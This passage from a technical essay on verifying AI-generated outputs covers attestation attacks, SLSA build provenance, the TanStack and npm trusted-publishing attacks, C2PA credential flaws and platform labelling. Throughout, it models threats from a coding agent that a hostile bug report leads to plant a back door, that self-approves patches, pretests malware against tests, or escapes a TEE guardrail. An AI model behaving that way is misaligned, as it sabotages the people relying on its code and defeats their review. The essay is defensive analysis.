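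*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's "Milan" server processors. The attack runs unauthorised code on the chip's built-in security processor, then exploits weak access controls to read the secret seed from which the attestation keys derive. An attacker with that seed can forge attestations, as with the key from TEE.fail, but needs no physical access. *πCreds* (2026) cites other attacks that forged AMD attestations or gave malicious host software access to memory protected by TDX.

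Attackers can sometimes get around a fix. Intel updated TDX to stop host software from pausing a protected machine after every instruction, a technique that helps attackers infer secrets. *TDXploit* describes an attack that bypassed the update more than 99.99% of the time. The bank can reject machines that lack a fix by checking the version numbers in their quotes, but only after someone has found the flaw and the manufacturer has fixed it.

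The host also supplies hardware description tables that the protected machine has to process. Some of these tables contain small programs, which the protected operating system runs with access to its own memory. The essay on physical integrity reports that Google published no signed reference values for the tables. An agent that controlled the host could supply a malicious table, and a customer would have no signed values to check it against.

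Attacks can also come from inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent that can run commands there could bypass the guardrail, and they suggest loading the agent only as text instructions. But a coding agent has to run commands, so the supplier should run the agent's tools in a different virtual machine from the runtime and its key. Apple follows a similar principle on Google's servers, where a separate protected machine with no outside inputs holds the attested keys.

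## Build provenance when AI output is packaged as software

The supplier merges the patch that its runtime signed into its source code, and a build service turns the source into the package that the bank installs. The package is a new file with a new digest, so the signature on the patch can't verify it, however well the hardware protected the signing key. Build provenance, a signed record of how a package was made, connects the package to particular source code. It also depends on the build service, and in 2026 attackers published malicious packages with valid provenance.

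### From source code to a package

Many projects automate the whole route from source to package. On GitHub, which hosts source code and owns npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, the process usually works like this:

1. A developer or an agent saves a change to the repository, which stores the source code and its history. Each saved state, called a commit, has a hash that identifies it.
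2. The change starts a workflow, a file of build instructions in the same repository. GitHub's build platform, GitHub Actions, runs the workflow on a temporary machine called a runner.
3. The runner downloads the outside libraries that the software needs, or restores them from a cache that earlier runs filled.
4. The runner builds the software and tests it.
5. The runner logs in to the registry and uploads the package.

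Much of the code that runs in steps 3 and 4 comes from outside the project, because libraries can include scripts that run during installation or testing. Any of this code could alter the package before the upload.

For step 5, projects used to store a long-lived npm password on the build platform. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced an alternative, in which the project's maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues an identity token that names the workflow, as in keyless signing, and npm allows the upload if the token matches the maintainer's settings. npm also publishes a provenance statement automatically, but only when both the package and its source repository are public, according to npm's *Trusted publishers*. A supplier with private payment code would need another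 tool to produce provenance.

npm's statements follow a format from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard that grades how far consumers can rely on build provenance. The main fields in SLSA's format might contain the following for the bank's update:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The package and its digest | Payment software 4.2.1 and its SHA-256 digest |
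| Build type | How to interpret the other fields | A GitHub Actions workflow |
| External parameters | Choices made outside the platform | The supplier's repository, main branch, release workflow |
| Internal parameters | Settings the platform chose | The type of runner |
| Resolved dependencies | Files the build fetched | The source commit and the outside libraries |
| Builder | The platform that vouches for the rest | GitHub's hosted runners |

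The dependency list may be incomplete. *package v1*, documentation for a software library that handles the format, describes the list's completeness as "best effort", even at SLSA's highest build level.

### The three build levels

SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels of assurance.

At Level 1, a provenance record exists, but it may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. It still helps catch mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that isn't in the official repository.

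At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, which protects the package against changes after the build. Forging the record takes a deliberate attack, although according to SLSA the attack may be easy. Part of the benefit is that the risk of being fired deters employees from cheating, but an AI agent doesn't face that risk.

SLSA Level 3 protects the build while it runs. The platform must prevent one run from influencing another, even within the same project, and keep the signing secrets away from the project's own build steps. Forging provenance at this level should require an exploit "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries", though a capable AI agent may well be able to carry one out.

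The levels differ in what must work correctly for the claim "this package came from this source through this workflow" to be true. Every level depends on the bank's verifier working correctly.

| Level | What else has to behave | How a coding agent could get in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone able to write or replace the record | Write a false record |
| 2 | The platform and all the code that runs during the build | Get its own code, or a library it has altered, to run during the build |
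| 3 | The platform's isolation and whoever defines the trusted build process | Exploit the platform or take over that process |

### A layout fixed in advance

A SLSA build record covers a single step. The open-source framework in-toto, whose statement format SLSA uses, can cover the whole sequence from writing the code to packaging it.

1. The project's owner signs a layout before the work begins. The layout lists the required steps, the keys that may sign for each step, and rules about which files each step may receive and produce.
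2. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the hashes of the files before and after it.
3. The verifier checks the layout's signature and confirms that every step has a record signed with a permitted key. It then checks that the files leaving one step match the files entering the next.

Suppose the supplier's layout requires three steps: writing, review and building. If someone edits the payment code after review, the build step's input hash won't match the review step's output hash, so verification will fail. It will also fail if nobody signed for the review.

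The build step is harder to check because it creates a new file. The owner can't put that file's digest in the layout beforehand, so the verifier has to accept whatever file the builder signs. An attacker who compromises the build can therefore produce a malicious package without breaking the layout's rules.

### How attackers published through TanStack's own workflow

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*. They did it without stealing an npm password. The SLSA project's account describes three weaknesses that the attackers used in sequence:

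1. **Untrusted code ran with trusted access.** The day before, an attacker had copied one of TanStack's repositories and submitted a pull request, a proposal to merge a change from the copy. One TanStack workflow ran the proposed code automatically, in the security context of the real repository. No maintainer had to approve the change first.
2. **That code poisoned a shared cache.** It put malicious files in the store of downloaded libraries, under the name that the release workflow would later look up. GitHub Actions let both workflows use the same cache.
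3. **The release workflow restored the cache.** Maintainers merged some unrelated changes, which started a release. The malicious code ran during the tests, found the workflow's identity token in the runner's memory, and used it to publish directly to npm. This bypassed the workflow's own conditions for publishing.

The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow, the main branch and GitHub's hosted runner. The attackers had also used the token to obtain genuine signatures through Sigstore. A consumer who compared the provenance with that of an earlier, legitimate release would have found nothing wrong.

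The packages ran malware as soon as someone installed them. It collected cloud credentials and login keys, then looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs was one of the companies affected downstream. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

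### Did Level 3 fail?

The SLSA project says that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. It was responding to several reports that the malicious packages had valid Level 3 provenance, which would mean that SLSA's strongest build level had failed. A Level 3 platform must prevent three things that happened in this attack: one build poisoning another's cache with false entries, code inside a build reaching the signing identity, and one run influencing the environment of a later run.

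SLSA's reply is right about its own standard, but partly by definition. Any platform that lets one build poison another falls short of Level 3, so an attack of this kind can never show a flaw in Level 3. It is more useful for the bank to know which level a package has, and it can't tell that from a valid signature. The provenance names the builder, but the bank has to find out separately what that builder guarantees.

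Level 3 doesn't cover the setting that let strangers' code run in the first place, which attackers can also exploit to steal credentials. Nor does it help if a project deliberately includes a library that turns out to be malicious, because an isolated platform would build that library into the package and record the process accurately.

To reach SLSA Level 3 on GitHub, a project's developers have to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own. The SLSA project concedes that this moves the trust root rather than removing it. The consumer has to trust whoever controls the shared workflow instead of every developer who can influence the project's build. An example in SLSA's *PROVENANCE FORMAT* identifies the builder by the address of a shared workflow in SLSA's own repository.

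This is still a good trade for the supplier. A coding agent with permission to edit the payment software can probably edit the build instructions stored next to it. To change a shared workflow, it would have to break into another organisation's repository. However, one successful break-in there could affect every project that uses the workflow.

### A failed run that published anyway

Both workflow runs that published malicious TanStack packages ended with the status "failure". The test step had detected a problem, but the malware had already used the token to publish. Standard SLSA tools don't check a run's status. The SLSA project points out that an alert for any package published during a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes.

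TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outside researchers, who noticed it after about 20 minutes. The alert would be easy to add but unreliable. The runs failed only because the malware accidentally broke the tests, and TanStack acknowledged that the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. A capable agent could run the project's public tests on its malware beforehand to make sure they pass.

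GitHub has since closed the particular route that the attackers took. In June 2026 it stopped less trusted workflows from changing the caches that other workflows use. It also changed its standard tool for fetching source code so that, by default, the tool no longer fetches outsiders' code in the workflows that attackers most often exploit.

The identity token is still exposed. The TanStack attackers extracted one, although npm's documentation says these tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". The documentation's sample workflow now turns caching off for releases, but it installs libraries, builds, tests and publishes in a single job with permission to request a token. Malicious code in any of those libraries could try to obtain the token. A project can reduce this risk by publishing from a separate job that runs no outside code.

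### The trusted publishing flaw

In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed a way to publish somebody else's npm package without running any code in their build. The weakness was in how npm identified the repository that a maintainer had authorised.

GitHub gives every repository a permanent number that stays the same if the owner renames or transfers the repository. The identity token contains this number, but according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm checked only the repository's name until the repository had published the package for the first time.

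An attacker could exploit this in three steps:

1. Find a package whose maintainer had authorised a repository but never published from it, and had since renamed, moved or deleted it.
2. Register the abandoned name on GitHub and add a workflow file with the expected filename.
3. Run the workflow. GitHub would issue a genuine token for that name, and npm would accept it.

In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, Zorz (2026) reports that Bloom carried out the full attack on a package of its own. The resulting release had valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined monthly downloads. GitHub retires the names of some popular repositories, but Bloom counted only names that anyone could still claim. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

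Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. According to npm's documentation, a new trusted publishing configuration now expires unless it is used for a successful publish within two days. The first successful publish binds the configuration to the repository's "immutable identity".

With the fix, npm still relies on the name for up to two days, but an attacker would have to claim it within that period. Zorz notes that GitHub didn't specify in its statement whether older configurations that had already published received the same binding.

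This attack exploited the false assumption that a repository's name would always belong to the same owner. Neither cryptography nor isolation would have prevented it. Finding names that have changed owners means checking thousands of packages against public records, which is tedious for a person but easy for an agent.

Agents also install packages, so such attacks can compromise them. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's machine. These figures come from Bloom's own customers and exclude each package's dependencies. Bloom also blocked one customer's agent from installing a package that had the flaw.

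### Recording how the source changed

A build record begins with a commit and doesn't cover how the code got there. SLSA dropped its requirements for source code in version 1.0 to concentrate on builds, and brought them back in version 1.2 as the Source Track. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

- Level 1 requires a version control system.
- Level 2 requires a permanent history, with a signed record of who made each change and when.
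- Level 3 requires the hosting service to enforce the organisation's own rules on protected branches. A branch is a separate line of development, and the protected ones are normally those used for releases.
- Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

The Source Track wouldn't have stopped the TanStack attack, because the malicious code entered through the cache and the source on the main branch was clean. It would be more useful against an attack like the one on Red Hat three weeks later. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how an attacker used a maintainer's account to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches. The workflow published more than 30 malicious packages with valid SLSA provenance. npm accepted them because a maintainer's trusted publishing settings specify the repository and workflow filename but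 not the branch.

The attacker never touched the protected main branch. A consumer that also required a source record from a protected branch could have rejected the packages, since a commit on a temporary branch wouldn't normally have such a record. Build provenance would have produced few of the warnings in these cases. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported another compromised package with valid provenance that September.

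### When an agent writes the source

Now suppose the supplier has none of TanStack's problems. Its platform meets Level 3, its repository names are secure, and nobody has tampered with the cache. As before, a hostile bug report has led the agent to add a back door, and the supplier merges the patch. The platform builds the package exactly as instructed. Every field in the provenance is accurate, and the bank's verifier accepts it, because the provenance shows only that the package was built faithfully from whatever the agent wrote.

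Provenance still helps because it restricts where an agent can hide a change. Without it, the agent could leave the source clean and alter only the finished package, where few people would look. With sound Level 3 provenance, the change has to be in the source, its libraries or the build instructions. Reviewers can read the source and the instructions before release, and investigators can find the commit afterwards.

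The benefit therefore depends on review, and the Source Track was written with human developers in mind. It defines a "trusted person" as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. How many people have to examine an agent's patch at Level 4 depends on how the agent submits it:

| How the agent submits the patch | What Level 4 requires | People who may actually read it |
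|---|---|---|
| Under its own account | Approval from two trusted people | Two |
| Under a developer's account | Approval from one other trusted person | One, if the developer didn't read it |
| As a "trusted robot" with an exception | No further approval | None |

SLSA allows the exception for automation such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's libraries, as long as nobody acting alone can influence the automation's identity or code. This is a reasonable safeguard for a conventional program, but a coding agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads. The person who wrote the hostile bug report changed what the agent did without touching its code. A supplier should therefore be very reluctant to give a coding agent this exception.

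If the agent uses a developer's account, the source record names the developer as the author. SLSA lets each hosting service choose the format of its source records, and the main fields of SLSA's build format don't identify the author. The bank may have no way to tell that an agent wrote the patch.

An in-toto layout could supply the missing information. It would include a writing step, in which the deployer runtime signs the hash of the agent's patch, and a review step, which requires signatures from two people. The hash of the reviewed patch would have to match the runtime's record, and the build would have to start from the reviewed source. The bank could then trace the package to a particular agent and confirm that two people had approved the agent's patch. The reviewers' keys would need to be somewhere the agent couldn't use them, or it could approve its own patch.

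The supplier can also require a person's approval after the build. With npm's staged publishing, an automated workflow can only submit a new version, and a maintainer has to approve its release using two-factor authentication. This setup would have interrupted the TanStack attack, because the attacker couldn't have used the stolen identity token to approve the 84 versions. It is less effective against a back door in the source, since the maintainer would see an expected release with a normal build record.

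Projects that still use passwords for automation can restrict them in a similar way. However, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these restricted tokens can still move a package's distribution tags, which are labels such as "latest" that determine which version npm installs by default. An agent with such a token couldn't release a new version by itself, but it could mount a rollback attack by pointing "latest" at an old version with a known flaw.

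## How consumers check where an output came from

The malicious TanStack packages had valid signatures, and a signature protects people only if someone checks it against a suitable rule. The bank's installer could check only that the supplier's update has a valid signature from anyone, but anybody with a free signing account can meet that rule. A stricter rule would also require that the supplier signed the update, that the expected builder made it from the expected repository, and that it is newer than the installed version.

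### Writing an acceptance policy

The bank's rules for what it will install make up its acceptance policy. Each rule blocks some attacks and misses others:

| Rule | Rejects | Still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Some valid signature exists | A file altered after signing | A malicious file signed by a stranger |
| The provenance names the supplier's repository | An impostor package from another repository | A malicious build from the right repository |
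| The provenance also names the expected builder and workflow | A package built outside the usual pipeline | The TanStack packages |
| A source record shows a protected branch | The Red Hat packages built from temporary branches | A back door that the reviewers approved |
| The version is no lower than the installed one | An old release with a known flaw | A new release with an unknown flaw |

Suzuki and Abe (2026), in *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems*, divide the checking of a credential, such as a digital diploma, into three steps. The verifier confirms the signature, works out what the signed statement means, and decides whether to accept it. Everyone who checks a signature with the same key gets the same result, but two verifiers can reach opposite decisions about the same statement because they need it for different purposes. They summarise the decision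 as:

> decision = D(E, A, R, P)

E is the evidence that a computer can check, A is the set of assumptions the verifier accepts without proof, R is the set of inference rules, and P is the policy. For the bank, E includes the package, its signature and its provenance, and A includes statements such as "this build platform keeps one run from influencing another", which the bank can't confirm by calculation.

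Suzuki and Abe recommend recording each assumption with its scope, its date and the person responsible. The TanStack evidence was genuine, but the assumption that builds were isolated was false. A bank that had written this assumption down would have known which past decisions to review.

### Trust stores and revocation

A verifier keeps its trust anchors in a trust store. It may also hold a list of acceptable signers, such as the EU's list of approved trust services. Alternatively, it can start from one anchor and follow a chain of signed statements to decide whether a signer belongs to a recognised group. Lists are easier to inspect, while chains let a large group change its membership without every verifier needing an update.

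Anyone who can edit the store can make the verifier accept a new signer, so the store, the policy and the verifier must all be on a machine that an AI agent can't change.

The verifier also needs to know whether an authority has revoked the signer's certificate. It can ask the authority about that certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), or download a certificate revocation list (CRL) covering many certificates. An OCSP request can reveal to the authority whose file the verifier is checking, while a CRL download reveals much less. The signer can also attach a recent OCSP answer to the file so that the verifier can work offline, but that answer won't reflect later revocations.

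The policy must also specify what the verifier does when a revocation check gets no answer. If it accepts the file anyway, an attacker who can block the verifier's network connection can keep using a revoked key.

### Handing the check to another party

Few organisations can verify every attestation for every library they install, so SLSA defines verification summary attestations. A trusted verifier examines the build record, the source record and any other evidence, then signs a short statement of its conclusion. A consumer, such as a bank, checks this one signature and confirms that the summary applies to the right package and policy.

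Independent rebuilders can also help by building the same source on their own machines, where a poisoned cache at the original builder doesn't affect them. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes, anyone can compare the original package with the rebuilt one. This comparison would have exposed the TanStack malware, but it can't expose a back door in the source.

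According to Suzuki and Abe, when a bank delegates a check to an outside party and receives evidence it can recheck, that evidence goes into E (evidence). If the party returns only a verdict, the bank has to add "this party checked correctly" to A (assumptions). Each further step delegated in this way adds another assumption.

They argue that choosing the assumptions can't be delegated. The bank can pay somebody to verify signatures, but if that party also decides whose signatures count, the decision is no longer the bank's own. This is partly true by definition, and most people do rely on a browser maker to choose their trust anchors. But accepting someone else's list is itself a choice of whom to trust.

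Delegation can still make the bank safer if an agent that controls the bank's own machines cannot also compromise the outside verifier. But thousands of consumers may choose the same verifier, and one successful attack on it would let the attacker deceive them all.

### Content Credentials from creation to display

Pictures, video and audio have their own provenance format, called Content Credentials. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta, publishes the specification. The first consumer camera to support the format was Leica's M11-P in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Many AI image generators now attach credentials.

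The signed record is called a manifest. C2PA (2025) describes its parts, which come together as follows:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes assertions, which are statements about the file. Every manifest must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding, which uses hashes to tie the manifest to the file.
2. The software can list ingredients, such as the original of an edited photograph, a clip used in a longer video, or the prompt given to an AI system.
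3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim.
4. It can add a signed timestamp from an outside authority and a statement that its certificate was still valid.
5. A validator, which may be a website or part of a social media platform, verifies the signature and hashes. It then follows the signer's certificate back to an authority on its trust list.
6. The validator or platform shows the viewer a label or a history of the file.

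The signer is usually the product that made or edited the file, or the company behind it. C2PA's trust list names the certification authorities that may issue certificates to these products. A product must pass C2PA's conformance programme before it can get one of these certificates, and each certificate records the product's security level.

An older interim trust list stopped accepting new certificates on 1 January 2026. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, validators can still use it but must distinguish its signers from those on the official list. C2PA's Verify website was still using the interim list in early 2026. Someone who checks a picture on such a site relies on the site's choice of trust anchors without seeing what that choice is.

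C2PA describes validation as checking whether a credential's record is well-formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known list. The assertions in a valid credential can still be false. For example, a certified camera will correctly sign a misleading picture of a staged scene.

### The camera that signed a pug flying a plane

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign an image taken by a different camera without C2PA support. He later made it sign a picture that came entirely from an AI generator, as described in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025):

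1. He generated a picture of a pug in an airline pilot's uniform.
2. He converted it to Nikon's raw image format and inserted it into a raw file from a second Z6III, which didn't have C2PA enabled.
3. He used the multiple-exposure mode on the C2PA-enabled camera, which combines several images into one. The camera signed the AI picture as its own.

Horshack never extracted the signing key. He used the camera as a signing oracle, and the resulting signature was mathematically perfect.

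Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. This stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud. Later that month Nikon told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could.

The remaining problem was that the available validation tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default, although C2PA's software could. When Horshack forced the check, his fake pictures failed validation.

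*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the actual revocation to November 2025. In tests months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed the revocation. Nikon's service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

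Trusted timestamps don't solve this. Like the timestamps in Sigstore's log, they show that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so a validator doesn't have to check the certificate's status online, as the Content Authenticity Initiative explains. This works well when a certificate simply expires. But the Nikon flaw existed from the day the feature launched, so the suspect signatures are the ones made before the revocation, while the certificates were still valid.

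### Other gaps between a valid credential and a true one

The Nikon validators were following C2PA's rules. Golaszewski and colleagues note that C2PA makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons and permits only OCSP. They consider this backwards because CRLs, which C2PA forbids, protect privacy better.

They also found three other ways for a credential to mislead:

- **Replaced timestamps.** The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced timestamps, and validators displayed the new dates without a warning.
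- **Unprotected parts of a file.** C2PA lets a signer exclude some bytes from the hash so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the GPS location. The researchers changed the location in one picture, and a validator displayed the false one.
- **Expired credentials.** A picture from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State was valid in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

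Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on C2PA yet for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. C2PA presents its conformance programme as an assurance that products meet the specification and its security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products, and that nobody examines the source code. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in its January 2026 specification but didn't address their remaining concerns in the April version.

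Most of these are faults in the rules and the software that can be fixed. A stricter validator could check revocation and warn about unprotected data without any change to the cryptography.

### When the credentials disappear

The easiest attack on a credential is to delete it. A screenshot contains only the picture, and many platforms discard metadata when they compress an upload. C2PA acknowledges that it offers no protection against complete removal. A file with no manifest might be an AI fake or an ordinary photograph from a camera that doesn't support C2PA.

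A strict viewer could treat every file without credentials as suspect, but *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that this would work only if authentic content carried credentials and most websites preserved them. At present, the rule would reject many genuine photographs.

Watermarks are embedded in the content itself. An image watermark is a faint pattern spread across the pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can find. Google's SynthID is the best-known example. Cropping or compressing an image can strip its metadata, but may damage the watermark without destroying it.

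A generator can watermark text by favouring certain words. In one common method, it uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, then makes the words in one half slightly more likely. A detector with the key counts how many words came from the favoured half. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, about 100 would come from that half by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would therefore be strong evidence of a watermark. But paraphrasing replaces many of the words and moves the count back towards 100. Code is harder to watermark because often only one next word will work.

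A watermark detector gives a statistical result, unlike a signature check, and it generally reveals less about a file's history. C2PA's "soft bindings" combine the two approaches. The validator uses a watermark, or a fingerprint computed from how the picture looks, to look up a stored copy of the file's lost manifest. This is less exact than matching a hash. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites attacks in which a picture is crafted to match another picture's soft binding and so inherits its provenance. It also warns that a file's credentials and watermark can contradict each other, so the viewer's policy has to specify which one takes precedence.

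Detection is also split between companies. Lead Stories (2026) reported in July that Gemini could recognise SynthID marks only in content from Google's tools. To check a picture from ChatGPT, users had to visit OpenAI's separate detector. Finding a mark is strong evidence of AI generation, but a user who finds none may just have tried the wrong detector.

### What platforms do with the marks

Most people see media on social platforms, so whether they learn about a credential depends largely on what the platform does with it. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), The Washington Post generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to open.

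Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran larger tests that month and in March 2026. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) report the newest test in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September they uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked for labels a day later.

| Test | What the testers uploaded | What platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
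| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video to eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts across five platforms | 169, or 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos, across five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads across four platforms | 36, or 61% |

Labelling has probably improved, but the tests used different files and platforms, so their results aren't directly comparable. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in Indicator's March test and 14 of 17 files in September. Of the other platforms tested in September, TikTok labelled 10 of 17 files, YouTube 5 of 8, and X 7 of 17.

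Platforms failed to label some files that were marked, since 15 of the 17 files had a machine-readable signal. TikTok didn't label either of the OpenAI files, although both had credentials and a watermark. YouTube also missed an OpenAI video, but in March it had labelled all the OpenAI content in Indicator's test, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, but Google's and OpenAI's detection tools still found their own companies' signals, which supports the case for watermarks. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added new credentials recording its own AI labels. When someone downloads a labelled video from one of the other platforms and posts it elsewhere, the label will often be lost.

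The same researchers also collected 10,722 posts by searching for topics such as war, floods, Donald Trump and AI itself, and examined 500 of them by hand. The platform had labeled only 33% of the posts they judged to be deepfakes on topics that pose public risks. The median deepfake had 160,000 views. The reviewers counted a post as generated or manipulated only if it showed clear visual signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

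### Whether anyone checks

As with model signing, good figures on how many developers verify signatures are hard to find. But the Nikon case shows how much defaults matter, since most people will never turn on a revocation check that their validator leaves off.

Ordinary users who do want to check have poor tools. In August 2026 Indicator looked for public detectors from 13 companies that make AI media tools and couldn't find a dedicated detector for seven of the companies. Only one of the available detectors recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

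Asking a chatbot is an unreliable way to check for Content Credentials. When The Decoder gave ChatGPT a video with valid credentials, ChatGPT replied that the video had none. Users can also lose the credentials by accident. Saving a Sora video through the browser's right-click menu produced a copy without them.

There is more research on how people respond to labels than on how often they verify signatures. Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise studies in which labels helped people recognise AI content. But other studies found that labels can reduce belief in true claims illustrated with AI, and increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. Labelling only some AI content can therefore do harm, because viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

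### Where the law puts the duty

Article 50 of the EU AI Act puts the main duty on providers of AI generators, who must add machine-readable marks to the output. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it visibly. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but under the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

The Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, which may cover much of what people post. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists labelling deepfakes as one optional measure.

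California also regulated AI providers before platforms. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Transparency Act has required providers with at least a million users to offer a public detection tool, though Indicator found that several large companies seemed not to comply. Another law, signed in October 2025, will require large platforms to make information about a file's origin "conspicuously available" from January 2027.

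China already puts duties on both generators and platforms. Its labelling measures, which Otsuka and colleagues list with the accompanying national standard, took effect in September 2025. Generators must mark their output, and platforms must check for the marks and label what they find. The measures cover platforms because credentials most often disappear there. In the EU, a platform can still delete the mark after a generator has met its duty to add it.

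## How consumers check the output itself

A label can go missing, and a valid one can accompany a malicious package or a misleading picture. The bank can also check the patch itself. This takes more work than verifying a signature, but it can reveal things about the patch that a signature can't, and the bank doesn't have to trust every machine that handled it.

### The end-to-end argument

The case for checking at the destination comes from network design. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argued that only the programs at the two ends of a connection can perform some functions completely.

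"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file between computers as its main example. The disk might misread the file, a program might garble it, the network might lose part of it, or either machine might crash. Engineers could protect each step separately, but then every program on the route would have to be correct, including those they didn't write. Storing a checksum with the file is simpler. After the transfer, the receiving program reads the copy back from its disk, recomputes the checksum and returns it to the sender, which compares the two checksums to detect faults anywhere on the route.

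Data can be corrupted unnoticed when consumers don't check it themselves. A network at MIT verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed transfers were reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and a faulty one swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. It corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand. A chain of signatures can have the same gap, because a change made within a stage before it signs will pass every later signature check.

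Some questions can be answered only at the destination. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a network can confirm it delivered a message, but the sender usually wants to know whether the receiving program acted on it. Similarly, a signature can show that the supplier released the patch, but the bank wants to know whether the patch fixes the bug and does nothing else.

Saltzer and colleagues still see a use for checks along the way, which can save time. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 500 packets arrives complete less than 1% of the time, so catching losses early avoids resending the whole file many times. But their argument concerns accidental faults and assumes that the final check is reliable. When the final check is imperfect and an agent is trying to get past it, earlier checks add security as well as speed.

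The bank has four main ways to check an output at its own end:

| Method | What the bank needs | What a pass proves | What the bank still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model again | The weights, the prompt and the random seed | This model very probably wrote this text from this prompt | Its own copy of the model and software |
| Verify a zero-knowledge proof | A proof from the provider and a fingerprint of the weights | This model produced this text from this prompt | The proof system and the source of the fingerprint |
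| Rebuild the software | The source code and build instructions | The package matches the source | The compiler, the libraries and any outside rebuilders |
| Check a formal proof | The program, a specification and a proof | The program meets the specification | The proof checker, the specification and the description of the machine |

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Suppose the supplier says that a particular open model wrote the patch, but the bank suspects a cheaper one. The bank could give the named model the same prompt and compare the result with the patch. But two runs of the same model often differ, even with random sampling turned off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a study that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model and got 80 different outputs.

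*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) traces this to rounding, which depends on the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Servers process requests in batches, and the order can change with the batch size, so another customer's request can alter the last digits of a calculation. This rarely changes the next token (a word or part of a word), but when it does, the model continues from different text. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, pairs of runs usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, then diverged quickly after the first difference.

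A server can force the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, but this is slow. In one test with 11 requests, making a single request repeatable cut the whole server's output from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Gond and colleagues propose generating text at full speed and then recomputing recent tokens in groups of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the server returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. An exact comparison still generally requires the bank and the supplier to use the same hardware and software.

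### Token-DiFR

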